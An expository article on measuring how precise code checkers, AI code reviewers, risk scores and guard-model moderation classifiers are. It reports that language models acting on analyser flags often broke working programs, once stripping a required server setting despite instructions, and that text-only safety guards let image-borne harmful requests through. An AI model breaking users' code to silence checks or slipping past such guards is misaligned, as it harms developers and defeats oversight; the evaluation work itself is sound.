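Queries (the equivalent of rules) in GitHub's CodeQL, which can trace how data moves through a program, can carry a precision label from "low" to "very high". The default suite for security scanning favours queries with high labels, and users who want to catch more can choose an extended suite that includes less precise ones. The labels help a team decide where to start, but a query's actual precision may vary between projects even though its label stays the same.

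### Coding rules and recorded faults

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, compared rule violations with faults that developers later recorded. They studied MISRA C 2004, a widely used set of 141 rules for writing safer C programs. They applied the rules to about 91,000 lines of C in NXP's driver software for a small card that lets a phone receive television.

NXP hadn't enforced any coding standard on this project. That made it a natural form of shadow mode, because programmers weren't removing violations just to satisfy a checker. The researchers proceeded as follows:

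1. They ran a checker on 214 versions of the software from August 2006 to June 2007 and recorded the line of every violation.
2. They followed each violation from one version to the next.
3. When a programmer changed or deleted the line, they looked up whether the change fixed a recorded fault. If it did, they counted the violation as correct.
4. They counted all other violations as wrong, including those still in the code at the end.

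The SZZ algorithm infers which changes are fixes, but the researchers didn't have to, because NXP's records linked each fix to a problem report. Like SZZ, their method still misses faults whose fix only adds lines, and it can count a violation as a real fault just because a fix changed the same line.

About 17% of all lines had been part of a fix, so a rule that picked lines at random would have about that precision. Boogerd and Moonen found that, of the 72 rules the software violated, nine did significantly better than random and 29 never pointed to a fixed line. They sorted the rules into three groups by whether violations rose and fell with the number of open faults. In the group that tracked open faults best, 7% of violations were on fixed lines, a lift of about 0.4.

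Nine out of 72 is a generous count, because four of the nine rules had only two violations each. In each case one of the two was on a fixed line, and two lines picked at random would include at least one fixed line 31% of the time. Rule 14.2, which forbids statements that have no effect, had the strongest result. Of its 258 violations, 26% were on fixed lines, and it is the only rule that would clearly pass a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests.

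Enforcing an imprecise rule can also add faults, because any change to working code may break something. Boogerd and Moonen cite Adams's estimate that a correction has a 15% chance of introducing a new fault. If that figure held here, enforcing a rule would add more faults than it removed when fewer than 15% of its violations were real faults. This would be true of 61 of the 72 rules.

Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the line-by-line comparison on a larger NXP project, a component of a television platform. The software violated 88 rules. Only 17% of its files changed during the project, and a file that nobody changes can't contain a recorded fix. A rule could therefore seem better than random just because programmers often broke it in files they were working on. When the researchers compared rules within the changed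 files only, 18 rules no longer seemed better than random. Ten still did, with precision between 10% and 40%.

Rule 14.2 wasn't among them. It had about 770 violations in the changed files, and only 2% were on fixed lines. Boogerd and Moonen say the two projects' lists share one rule, 8.1, which requires programmers to declare a function before using it. The updated version of the first study also lists rule 12.13, which would make two shared rules. The lists overlap this little even though both projects came from the same company and had similar processes, so a rule's precision on other projects is weak evidence of its precision on a new one.

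Adding up the published figures for the changed files shows what a team would have gained by enabling only the ten best rules.

| Rules enabled | Violations | On lines later fixed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 | about 50,000 | about 1,490 | 3% |
| All except rule 2.2 | about 17,000 | about 730 | 4% |
| The ten best | about 1,950 | 281 | 14% |

The selection removes 96% of the violations and makes the remainder nearly five times as precise, but it loses about 80% of the violations on fixed lines. This loss is less serious than it looks, because half of all violations on fixed lines come from rule 2.2, which forbids one style of comment, and a comment can't make a program fail. Without rule 2.2, the ten best rules keep 38% of them.

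The 14% is probably too high for future code, because the researchers chose the ten rules using the same data. A software architect on the project also doubted some of the choices. He thought the three rules about converting between number types were related to known faults, but considered the others less harmful.

Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting a project with a small set of rules suited to its field and adding others as they are shown to predict faults. In *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009), they apply the approach to three industrial projects and also use a project's history to rank violations. The two NXP studies can't show whether programmers who followed the selected rules would have written fewer faults, because nobody on either project was following those rules.

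### Flags on AI-written code

Meta measured the precision of its Insecure Code Detector in 2023. The detector is a collection of static analysis rules that later became the basis of CodeShield, a filter for code written by language models. Researchers labelled 50 model outputs in each programming language by hand and reported 96% precision and 79% recall.

The recall figure is hard to apply to other code. Meta created the test prompts from open-source code that the detector had already flagged, so the test contained many of the weaknesses that the detector's rules describe and probably few others.

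Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how much this kind of selection matters. They had three language models write Python programs and checked the results with two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit. To judge whether a program was really insecure, they used evidence that didn't depend on the analysers. Each of their three benchmarks supplied a different kind:

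- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no pattern in the code that an analyser could match.
- BaxBench asks for web applications, and a program is insecure if an attack on the running application succeeds. The researchers used 84 of its tasks.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because an analyser had flagged a model's solution to each. An AI judge decides whether the program is secure.

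The table covers only programs that worked. It omits the smallest model's results on BaxBench, where that model produced only 12 working programs. The Qwen2.5 models are from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other model is DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Benchmark | Model | Insecure (base rate) | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5 14B | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 0.95 |
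| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5 72B | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 0.99 |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 1.21 |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 1.11 |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 0.94 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5 14B | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5 72B | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 1.05 |

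In the first row, 83% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 87% of all working programs, so picking working programs at random would have been slightly more precise. The flags would still have met a precision requirement of 80%. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged programs and 41.0% of all its working ones. This reverses the usual difficulty with rare failures, because failures here were so common that precision looked good even though the flags carried almost no information.

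The highest lift, 1.21, is based on 12 flagged programs, nine of them insecure. The Wilson interval for that 75% precision runs from 47% to 91%, which includes the base rate of 62%. The true interval is wider because the researchers pooled three runs of the same tasks.

Recall was 80% to 94% on RiskyPy, whose tasks came from flagged code, but 4% to 6% on SecEvalPlus. An analyser's recall can therefore vary widely with the collection of programs it is tested on. Meta's 79% is close to the RiskyPy figures, as expected, since its test was built in a similar way.

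These figures treat the whole program as one output. A flag on a harmless line counts as correct if the program has an unrelated weakness elsewhere, so the share of flags that identify a real weakness could be lower than the figures. The figures could also be too low, because tests and attacks may miss a weakness that the analyser found.

The RiskyPy figures also depend on how strict the judge is. To check the AI judge, Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced software engineers label the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on only 33 (a kappa of 0.36). One called 20 of the 50 programs insecure and the other called 33 insecure, so the base rate was 40% or 66% depending on the engineer. The AI judge agreed with the two engineers 74% and 72% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an expert, but the experts disagreed so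 much that a lift of 1.05 can't be distinguished from 1.

The results apply to two fast analysers with their standard settings, on short Python programs. CodeQL might do better because it examines how data flows between functions, but it was too slow for this experiment, which ran the analyser after every line. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the results of both Semgrep and CodeQL on AI-written code often differed from experts' judgments.

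### When a model acts on the flag

A developer who distrusts a flag can ignore it and leave the code unchanged. Lunghi and colleagues found that language models often act on a wrong flag and break the program.

They tested several ways of passing flags to a model. In one, called Steering, Semgrep checks the program each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep flags a line, the system deletes that line and everything after it, adds the warning and a suggested fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. The prompt tells the model to follow the suggestion only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

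Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% on RiskyPy, but lowered it from 38.9% to 28.6% on BaxBench. Steering didn't significantly improve either Qwen model on any benchmark.

Results varied greatly by rule. Of Semgrep's 225 rules, only 11 interrupted a model, and six of them did so often enough to judge. In the table, "fixed" means an insecure program became secure and still worked, and "broke" means a working program stopped working. In the remaining cases, the flag stayed, the program was already secure or broken, or it worked but was still insecure.

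| What the rule flags | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text as program code | 21 fixed, 0 broke (of 33) | 2 fixed, 23 broke (of 63) | 0 fixed, 6 broke (of 19) |
| An unsafe XML parser | 30 fixed, 2 broke (of 99) | 9 fixed, 6 broke (of 99) | 0 fixed, 2 broke (of 33) |
| Loading objects from an unsafe file format | 7 fixed, 2 broke (of 12) | 3 fixed, 6 broke (of 14) | 1 fixed, 4 broke (of 6) |
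| Passing commands through the system shell | 4 fixed, 5 broke (of 45) | 1 fixed, 3 broke (of 48) | 0 fixed, 5 broke (of 18) |
| Fetching a web address chosen while the program runs | 2 fixed, 5 broke (of 73) | never interrupted | never interrupted |
| A server that accepts outside connections | 0 fixed, 18 broke (of 78) | 0 fixed, 13 broke (of 82) | 0 fixed, 7 broke (of 27) |

The counts are rough because the researchers counted each broken program against every rule that had fired on it, and pooled three runs of each task for DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model. Still, the pattern makes sense. Replacing an unsafe XML parser means swapping one library for another, and two of the three models gained from that rule. Stopping a calculator program from running text as code requires a new way of evaluating formulas, which DeepSeek could usually write and the Qwen models usually couldn't. The 72-billion-parameter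 Qwen model did little better than the 14-billion one.

Severity labels did not help in choosing which rules to enable. Semgrep classifies both the XML rule and the shell rule as errors, its more serious category. The XML rule was the most widely useful of the six, but with every model, the shell rule broke more programs than it fixed.

Whether to enable a rule depends on which model will receive its flags. With DeepSeek, the rule against running text as code fixed 21 programs and broke none. With the larger Qwen model, the same rule fixed two programs and broke 23, so enabling it would make sense only if the benefit of fixing a weakness were at least 11.5 times the harm of breaking a program. That is possible if tests catch every broken program with little effort.

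The last rule in the table only caused harm. BaxBench tasks require the model to write a server that accepts connections from outside its container, because otherwise nobody can reach it. Semgrep flags the setting that allows those connections as a risk. In 79 of 83 cases where the program had worked without Steering, the models removed the required setting, despite instructions to put the task first. A developer might not notice the problem until deployment, because a server that accepts only local connections can seem to work on the machine where it runs.

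Google's measure would not reveal this harm. All 83 flags were wrong, but if a team counted each of the 79 changes as a positive action, only four flags would be effective false positives. The rate would be 5%, within Google's 10% limit.

### Fewer flags without more security

A team that judges its monitor by how many flags disappear can easily overestimate the benefit. Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of giving analyser results to three models on RiskyPy, for a total of 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and had no flags rose significantly in all 12, but the share that worked and were secure, according to the independent judge, rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

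| Model on RiskyPy | Working and unflagged, before and after Steering | Working and secure, before and after Steering |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

For both Qwen models, the number of clean programs more than doubled while the number of good programs fell slightly. Some programs no longer contained the flagged pattern but were still insecure, and many of the flags that disappeared had been false alarms. The raw flag rate is even more misleading because it includes broken programs. One method cut the smaller Qwen model's flag rate from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52% of the model's programs were then unflagged and didn't work.

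Even DeepSeek's improvement may have had little to do with the analyser. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without being given any flags, raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs to 63.5%, almost as high as Steering did. The analyser's clearest advantage was that it required less generated text. Self-Refine generated about 18 times as much text as writing the program once, and Steering less than twice as much.

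Lunghi and colleagues recommend showing the model only flags from rules that have a simple, local fix, and leaving out any flags that conflict with the task. They also suggest letting the model contest a flag by explaining why the task requires the flagged behaviour. DeepSeek sometimes kept flagged behaviour even without that option. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches any web address the user supplies, and DeepSeek kept that behaviour in 53.4% of the cases where Semgrep flagged it.

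## AI code reviewers and risk scores in use

A static analysis rule raises the same kind of flag every time, so a team can count its mistakes and decide whether to switch it off. An AI reviewer writes free-form comments, which a team has to sort into kinds before it can switch off the weak ones. ByteDance, Google and Cursor have each found a way to sort and filter these comments, and each company measured its own results.

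### Turning comments into rules

Google released AutoCommenter to volunteers in 2022 and to all its developers in October 2023. The tool ties every comment to a written guideline. Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, explain that its model reads a source file and outputs a location, a confidence score, and a link to the guideline that the code violates, with each link serving as a rule.

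At first, the team showed only comments with confidence above 0.98. When it checked several hundred predictions by hand, about 80% of those below the threshold were also correct. Setting a separate threshold for each programming language didn't help much, because the model's confidence scores were higher for some guidelines than others, whether or not its predictions were correct. The team then used past reviews to set a threshold for each guideline. It also hid comments on lines the author hadn't changed, because developers seldom act on them. These would have made up 80% of all comments.

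*BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer at ByteDance that has 219 rules for five programming languages and more than 12,000 weekly users. ByteDance wrote the rules first, then trained a model to apply them. It drew the rules from static analysis checks that its developers already tended to accept and from human reviewers' comments. The AI reviewer labels each of its comments with a category, such as "null pointer exception", and ByteDance can block a category without retraining the model.

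ByteDance tested its AI code reviewer on 1,397 code samples, of which 767 broke a rule. The reviewer had a precision of 17% when trained on randomly chosen review comments, and 57% when trained on the same amount of data organised by rule. However, an AI judge decided which comments were correct, and ByteDance had built the judge and the reviewer on the same language model, so the judge may have marked some of the reviewer's mistakes as correct. High precision is also easier to reach on these samples than on ordinary code, because more than half of them broke a rule.

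### Filtering comments with a second model

Even the better version flagged problems that didn't exist, such as an underscore in a variable name that had none. More training didn't fix this, so ByteDance added a second model to filter out bad comments. In the same test, the filter raised precision from 57% to 66% and lowered recall from 46% to 40%. It had the largest effect on comments about code defects, raising their precision from 54% to 69%, and no effect on comments about performance.

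ByteDance tried three answer formats for the filter on another 400 comments. When the filter answered only yes or no, 63% of the comments it kept were correct. Reasoning before answering gave 66% but took 31 seconds per comment. Answering first and explaining afterwards gave 77% and took 1.7 seconds per comment, because the system needs only the first word of the reply.

ByteDance chose the third format. Its published rates imply that about 200 of the 400 comments were correct before filtering, and that the filter kept about 138 of those and 41 of the wrong ones. The filter therefore removed nearly a third of the correct comments along with four-fifths of the wrong ones. Sun and colleagues accept this loss because they found that developers who get too many comments ignore all of them.

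ByteDance's staff measure precision in live use by labeling a sample of comments every day, usually no more than 10% of them. Precision stayed at about 25% for the first three weeks, before the rules and the filter existed. Over the following months, the first model's precision rose from 28% to 63%, and precision after filtering rose from 36% to a peak of 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first model. The 75% is from the best of 18 weeks, so it probably overstates the usual precision a little.

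### Removing rules that developers ignore

Labelling takes a lot of work, and it doesn't show whether developers want the comments. ByteDance therefore also tracks a kind of fix rate it calls the Outdated Rate. This is the share of comments developers saw in a given week for which somebody later changed at least one of the flagged lines.

ByteDance assesses each rule over 14 days against a precision of 65% and an Outdated Rate of 25%, each give or take 5 percentage points. If precision is low, the team collects the mistakes and retrains the model on them. If precision is high but the Outdated Rate is low, meaning developers don't change the flagged code, the team considers removing the rule.

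ByteDance's results for Go, one of its main languages, show why it needs to measure both precision and the Outdated Rate. For the first ten weeks, the Outdated Rate stayed near 15% even though precision was rising. It reached about 20% after ByteDance expanded the set to 73 rules. In week 14 the team began removing weak rules, and by week 18 the rate was 26.7%. The rate for comments by ByteDance's human reviewers is between 35% and 46%.

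Comments about "magic numbers", such as a bare 100 in a formula, are an example of correct advice that people don't want. They made up about a fifth of all comments, and developers changed the code after only 19% of them. In a survey of 137 users, 17 complained of correct but unnecessary comments and 15 of incorrect ones.

Removing such a rule raises the average even if the remaining comments are no better. The Outdated Rate averages about 23.5% across all the categories that Sun and colleagues list. Without the magic-number comments it would be 24.7%, but ByteDance would lose about a sixth of the comments that were followed by a change. Part of the rise to 26.7% therefore comes from removing such rules, and the total number of useful comments could have fallen.

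A fix rate also does not measure severity. Developers changed the code after 32% of comments about spelling but only 12% of comments about SQL injection, a weakness that lets attackers send their own commands to a database. A team that removed rules by fix rate alone would keep the spelling rule and drop the security one. The evidence against the security rule is weak, because the published percentages suggest only about 26 SQL injection comments, three of them followed by a change. The Wilson interval for that fix rate runs from 4% to 29%.

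### Suppressing advice that nobody can act on

Google relied on developers' clicks. It defined AutoCommenter's useful ratio as

useful ratio = comments with a thumbs up or "Please fix" / all comments with feedback

After several months the ratio was still about 54%, and Google wanted 80% before a wider launch. In April 2023 it asked 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 comments that had already received clicks, without telling them what the clicks were. They rated 60% useful.

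Several kinds of bad comment recurred. Some linked to a full page of dense advice, leaving the code's author to guess which part applied. Others were correct but trivial, such as pointing out a missing full stop at the end of a code comment. In C++, the model had learned to recommend one function over a similar one, and did so even where the second was the right choice.

Google found 17 guidelines whose comments people couldn't act on. Without them, the useful ratio for the same set of comments would have been 66% by developers' clicks and 74% by raters' judgement. These figures are too high as a forecast, because Google picked the 17 guidelines for their poor results on the same comments. It then suppressed five similar guidelines and rewrote the summaries for the most common guidelines. After these changes, the ratio in live use reached the 80% target, although nobody can tell how much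 of the rise came from suppression rather than better summaries.

An 80% useful ratio is a looser standard than Tricorder's. It allows 20% of clicks to be negative, twice the 10% limit that Google sets for its static analysers.

In July 2023, Google turned AutoCommenter on for a random half of its developers and compared them with the rest, a test few AI reviewers get. It found no significant difference in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed. Developers with AutoCommenter wrote code slightly faster. Google concluded that the tool did no harm and gave it to everyone. So an AI reviewer can meet its target for useful comments without measurably saving human reviewers time.

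### Rules learned from feedback

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has automated more of this process in its reviewer, Bugbot. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, lists three signals that Bugbot collects from each merged pull request:

- Developers' reactions to its comments, such as a downvote.
- Their replies, which may explain what was wrong with a comment.
- Comments by human reviewers about problems that Bugbot missed.

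Bugbot turns these into candidate rules, which are extra instructions for its later reviews of that project. It tests a candidate against incoming pull requests before the rule has any effect, much like shadow mode. If the evidence is good, the rule becomes active. Bugbot can disable an active rule that keeps drawing negative reactions. Developers can also edit or delete rules.

Zhao does not quantify the evidence needed to promote or disable a rule. One project may produce only a few reactions to each rule, so which rules are kept could depend on luck. More than 110,000 projects had turned learning on, but Bugbot had generated only about 44,000 rules, so at least three in five of those projects had no learned rule.

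*Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the resolution rate as the share of reported bugs that the author has resolved by the time the pull request is merged, as judged by an AI model. Cursor checked the model's verdicts with the people who wrote the code and found that nearly all were correct. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the company ran 40 major experiments and the rate rose from 52% to over 70%. The rate had reached 78% by the time Cursor launched learned rules, and Zhao credits the whole rise to offline experiments.

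Bugbot also reported more bugs, up from 0.4 per review to 0.7. This implies that the number of bugs developers resolved more than doubled, from about 0.2 per review at the start to 0.5 in January, while the number left unresolved stayed at about 0.2. These counts are much stronger evidence of improvement than the resolution rate alone, which Cursor could have raised by reporting only the easiest bugs.

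Zhao treats the unresolved bugs as false positives, but a developer can leave a real bug unfixed or change correct code to satisfy a wrong comment. Such unnecessary changes may become more common because Cursor has released Autofix, which sends an AI agent to fix whatever Bugbot reports, and developers may accept its fixes without checking the comments.

### Comparing fix rates

Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's reviewer, which has no list of rules to prune, to make fewer but more reliable comments. They had people rate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. An ordinary GPT-5 model that saw only the changed lines found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. The model trained for reviewing made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

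Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written by OpenAI's Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer works about as well on AI-written code, but acknowledge that the two groups of changes may differ. The gap could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code are wrong, that people care less about code they didn't write, or that they abandon an agent's change altogether when a comment reveals a serious problem. Distinguishing between these explanations would require more than fix rates, such as an audit of a few hundred comments from each group.

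The companies' figures look comparable but measure different things.

| Reviewer | What counts as acting on a comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| BitsAI-CR, on Go | Somebody later changes a flagged line | 26.7% |
| Human reviewers at ByteDance | The same | 35–46% |
| AutoCommenter | The author's change resolves the issue | about 40% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on Codex's code | The author changes the code | 46% |
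| OpenAI's reviewer, on people's code | The author changes the code | 53% |
| Bugbot | An AI judge finds the bug resolved at merging | 78% |

AutoCommenter's figure depends on whether you count every comment that disappears or only those where the author fixed the issue. Google compared 6,000 pairs of files, one from when AutoCommenter commented and one from when the author merged the change. In half of the pairs, the comment no longer appeared. Google checked 40 of those by hand and found that the author had fixed the issue in 80% of them, which means about 40% of all the pairs were fixed. With only 40 checks, the true share could be anywhere from about 33% to 45%.

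Cursor did apply one measure to several products, using public projects.

| Product | Resolution rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bugbot | 78% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 49% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 31% | 21,031 |

This is fairer than comparing the companies' own figures, but Cursor ran the comparison and had spent months tuning Bugbot to score well on this measure. Projects also choose their own reviewers, so the products were not reviewing the same code. The table doesn't show how many bugs each product reported, so a product that comments on everything may rank low even if it finds the most bugs.

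AI code reviewers score higher when measured by users' clicks than by changes to the code. More than 80% of reactions to OpenAI's reviewer are positive, but only about half of its comments lead to a change. For AutoCommenter, the figures are about 80% and 40%. As with Tricorder, most of the comments that people ignore get no clicks, so they aren't counted. Only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review received any feedback.

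### Bugs that human reviewers missed

Linux kernel developers use "Fixes:" tags to link bugs to the commits that caused them. These tags make it possible to measure what a reviewer overlooks, which fix rates can't measure.

In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that code review has always determined how fast large open-source projects move. Their team at Google built Sashiko to review proposed kernel changes. It examines each change several times, looking for different problems such as memory errors or security holes. It then merges duplicate findings, tries to filter out false positives and rates the severity of the rest.

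Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports that Sashiko, using the Gemini 3.1 Pro model, found 53% of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs with "Fixes:" tags. A couple of months earlier it had found just over 30%. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, since they had made it into the kernel.

This test of recall is harder than most because it excludes the bugs that human reviewers caught. Like OpenAI's test on known bugs, it covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't measure precision.

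Gushchin says false positives are much harder to measure. To calculate a false positive rate, the team would need a collection of changes known to have no faults, and he asked other developers to help build one. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, replied that he wasn't sure such changes existed. From reading reviews, Gushchin had the impression that Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises too many trivial issues. The documentation, Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false positives as a grey area.

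Sashiko's developers later reported a larger count, covering 1,500 threads, in which about 85% of findings were valid and 10% were false. Accuracy was almost 97% for findings of critical or high severity. These are the best figures reported for Sashiko's precision, but they are self-reported and depend heavily on whether a correct but trivial comment counts as valid.

Kernel developers disagree sharply about Sashiko. In the discussion *Stop false review statements*, one refuses to count its comments as a review, citing its many false positives, while another trusts its feedback significantly more than human reviews.

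### Counting reviews or comments

In March 2026 this disagreement turned into an argument about how often Sashiko was right. Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management changes go forward, wanted authors to respond to everything Sashiko reported. He searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and counted the replies. In 22 cases the author agreed that the change needed alterations, in two the author said it didn't, and in one Morton couldn't tell. Another 10 to 15 authors hadn't replied. Morton called this "a really high hit rate".

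Stoakes (2026), in *Re: mm/huge_memory*, raised two objections. First, the 22 reviews counted as correct were 88% of the 25 that got replies, but if ten other authors hadn't replied, they were 63% of all 35. Second, Morton had counted a review as correct if at least one comment in it was right, but in Stoakes's experience only about half of the individual comments were valid.

The two men's figures are compatible. If each comment has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of at least one correct comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management changes, or about 2.3 per review. At that rate, if 50% of comments were right, roughly 80% of reviews would look correct by Morton's method.

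Morton proposed requiring authors to answer every comment, so precision per comment matters most here. At 50% precision, 100 reviews averaging 2.3 comments each would leave authors with 115 wrong comments to answer. Stoakes pointed out that some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they're right. He also worried that a newcomer might keep rewriting good code to satisfy mistaken comments.

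Some of the burden comes from correct comments. In the Microsoft employee's analysis, about 9% of findings concern bugs that were in the code before the author touched it. These findings are concentrated in 19% of reviews, where they take up more than a quarter of the text on average. Such a finding is a true positive if the aim is to improve the kernel, but a false positive if the aim is to decide whether to accept the change. The analysis sorted findings by their wording and didn't check whether they were correct.

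Stoakes suggested that maintainers consider only critical and high-severity findings, and only when checking them doesn't take too long. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Gushchin (2026) had already suggested emailing only the reviews that reveal serious bugs, or sending every review to the author and copying in maintainers only when there are serious concerns. He also promised not to send public emails to any part of the kernel community unless its maintainers agreed.

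If the developers' 97% figure is accurate, this would give maintainers a very precise reviewer. But it would also discard real bugs that Sashiko rates as minor. Gushchin notes that the prompts Sashiko builds on were originally written to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing real issues, and that their author was now relaxing them.

### Holding risky changes

An AI code reviewer points to a fault that somebody can check, while a risk score only estimates how likely a change is to cause trouble. Meta gives its code changes such a score and holds back the riskiest ones. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) evaluated several models for scoring changes, trained on past changes that had caused severe incidents for users.

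Lift is the share of incidents caught divided by the share of changes held. If Meta held 5% of changes at random, it would catch about 5% of incidents, for a lift of 1. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Precision also depends on how many changes cause incidents, and the last two columns assume that 1 in 1,000 do.

| Changes held | Incidents caught | Lift | Precision | Changes held per incident caught |
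|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 | 0.37% | 267 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 | 0.28% | 358 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 | 0.17% | 591 |

At this base rate, more than 99% of the held changes would have been harmless. Even a model that caught every incident by holding 5% of changes would hold 50 changes for each incident, a precision of only 2%. By the standards Google and ByteDance apply to comments, Meta would have to switch the score off.

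The 5% level can still be worth using, because a short delay costs much less than an outage. If holding a change costs $50 and prevents the incident it would have caused, this level breaks even when an incident costs about $13,000. Meta uses it at weekends and has stricter levels for other periods. The stricter levels catch fewer incidents per extra change held. Going from 10% to 50% catches one more incident for every 705 extra changes held, which is only about 1.4 times the rate expected from choosing those changes at random.

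Language models trained for the task improved on logistic regression mainly at the lower levels. At the 10% level, the best one caught roughly 42% of incidents, about 1.5 times as many as logistic regression. That raises the lift from 2.8 to 4.2, and Meta would hold about 236 changes for each incident caught. At the 50% level the gain was only about 5%, since logistic regression already caught most of the incidents.

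## Content moderation and misuse classifiers

Meta can tolerate holding hundreds of harmless code changes for each incident it prevents, because a held change is only delayed. A wrong flag from a moderation classifier does more damage, because the classifier often removes a post or blocks an answer outright. Wrong flags are also harder to count in moderation, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a post breaks a policy, whereas a faulty program eventually crashes.

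### From a written policy to a measured classifier

Developers usually evaluate a moderation classifier in five steps:

1. They write a policy that defines each category. A self-harm policy might forbid instructions but let people describe their own past.
2. People label a collection of messages according to the policy.
3. The classifier gives each message a score in each category.
4. The developers choose a threshold for each category.
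5. They compare the flags with the labels and calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate for each category.

Many published tests don't score the category a monitor assigns. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to check conversations with other AI models. A guard model first decides whether a message is safe or unsafe, and names a category only if it judges the message unsafe. Because guard models and datasets define their categories differently, they scored only the safe-or-unsafe decision.

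A team that switches categories on and off needs to know how often flagged messages belong to the flagged category, as well as how often they are unsafe. For example, if a guard model raises 100 flags for self-harm, 60 of the messages might be about self-harm, 25 might be threats against other people and 15 might be harmless. Precision is then 85% if any unsafe message counts as correct, but 60% if the message must be about self-harm.

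### What test sets leave out

Some test sets contain only harmful requests, so they measure only recall. Two of the sets Liu and colleagues used, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, are of this kind. A guard model that labeled everything unsafe would get a perfect score on both.

In one experiment, they adjusted each guard model's scores to remove any bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" that appears when the prompt is blank. The guard model WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the adjustment multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200 on every prompt. The error in its confidence scores fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but rose from 34% to 59% on a moderation test set from OpenAI, where most messages are harmless. A developer who tested only on the first two sets would have concluded that the adjustment made the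 scores much more accurate.

A test on harmful requests alone also can't distinguish a classifier with poor recall from one that never receives the input. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes tests of two text-only guards on requests sent as images. Both blocked none of the 100 harmful requests and none of the 200 harmless ones, because they couldn't read images.

The choice of harmless requests matters too, as it did for the detectors of hijacked agents. The same researchers tested each guard on ordinary harmless requests and on "adversarially hard" ones, which are easily mistaken for harmful requests. They report each guard's discrimination (Youden's J), which is the share of harmful requests it blocks minus the share of harmless requests it blocks. The difference between a guard's two discrimination figures is the increase in its false positive rate on the hard requests.

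| Guard | Discrimination, ordinary harmless requests | Discrimination, hard harmless requests | Rise in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text-only guard, on text | 87 points | 22 points | 65 points |
| Second text-only guard, on text | 80 points | 71 points | 9 points |
| Guard for text and images | 85–88 points | 18–23 points | 62–70 points |

The first guard must have blocked between 65% and 78% of the hard harmless requests, so a harmful request was only about 1.3 times as likely to trigger it as a hard harmless one. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its precision would be about 57% if the harmless requests were hard and at least 88% if they were ordinary, so a developer could publish either figure depending on which kind the test used.

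Live precision depends on how often users send hard requests, so neither figure predicts it. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are hard, and a guard wrongly flags 65% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be 1.8%, and hard requests would cause nearly three-quarters of the wrong flags. Nurses, novelists and security researchers probably send more of these requests than other people do, so they would get most of the wrong flags.

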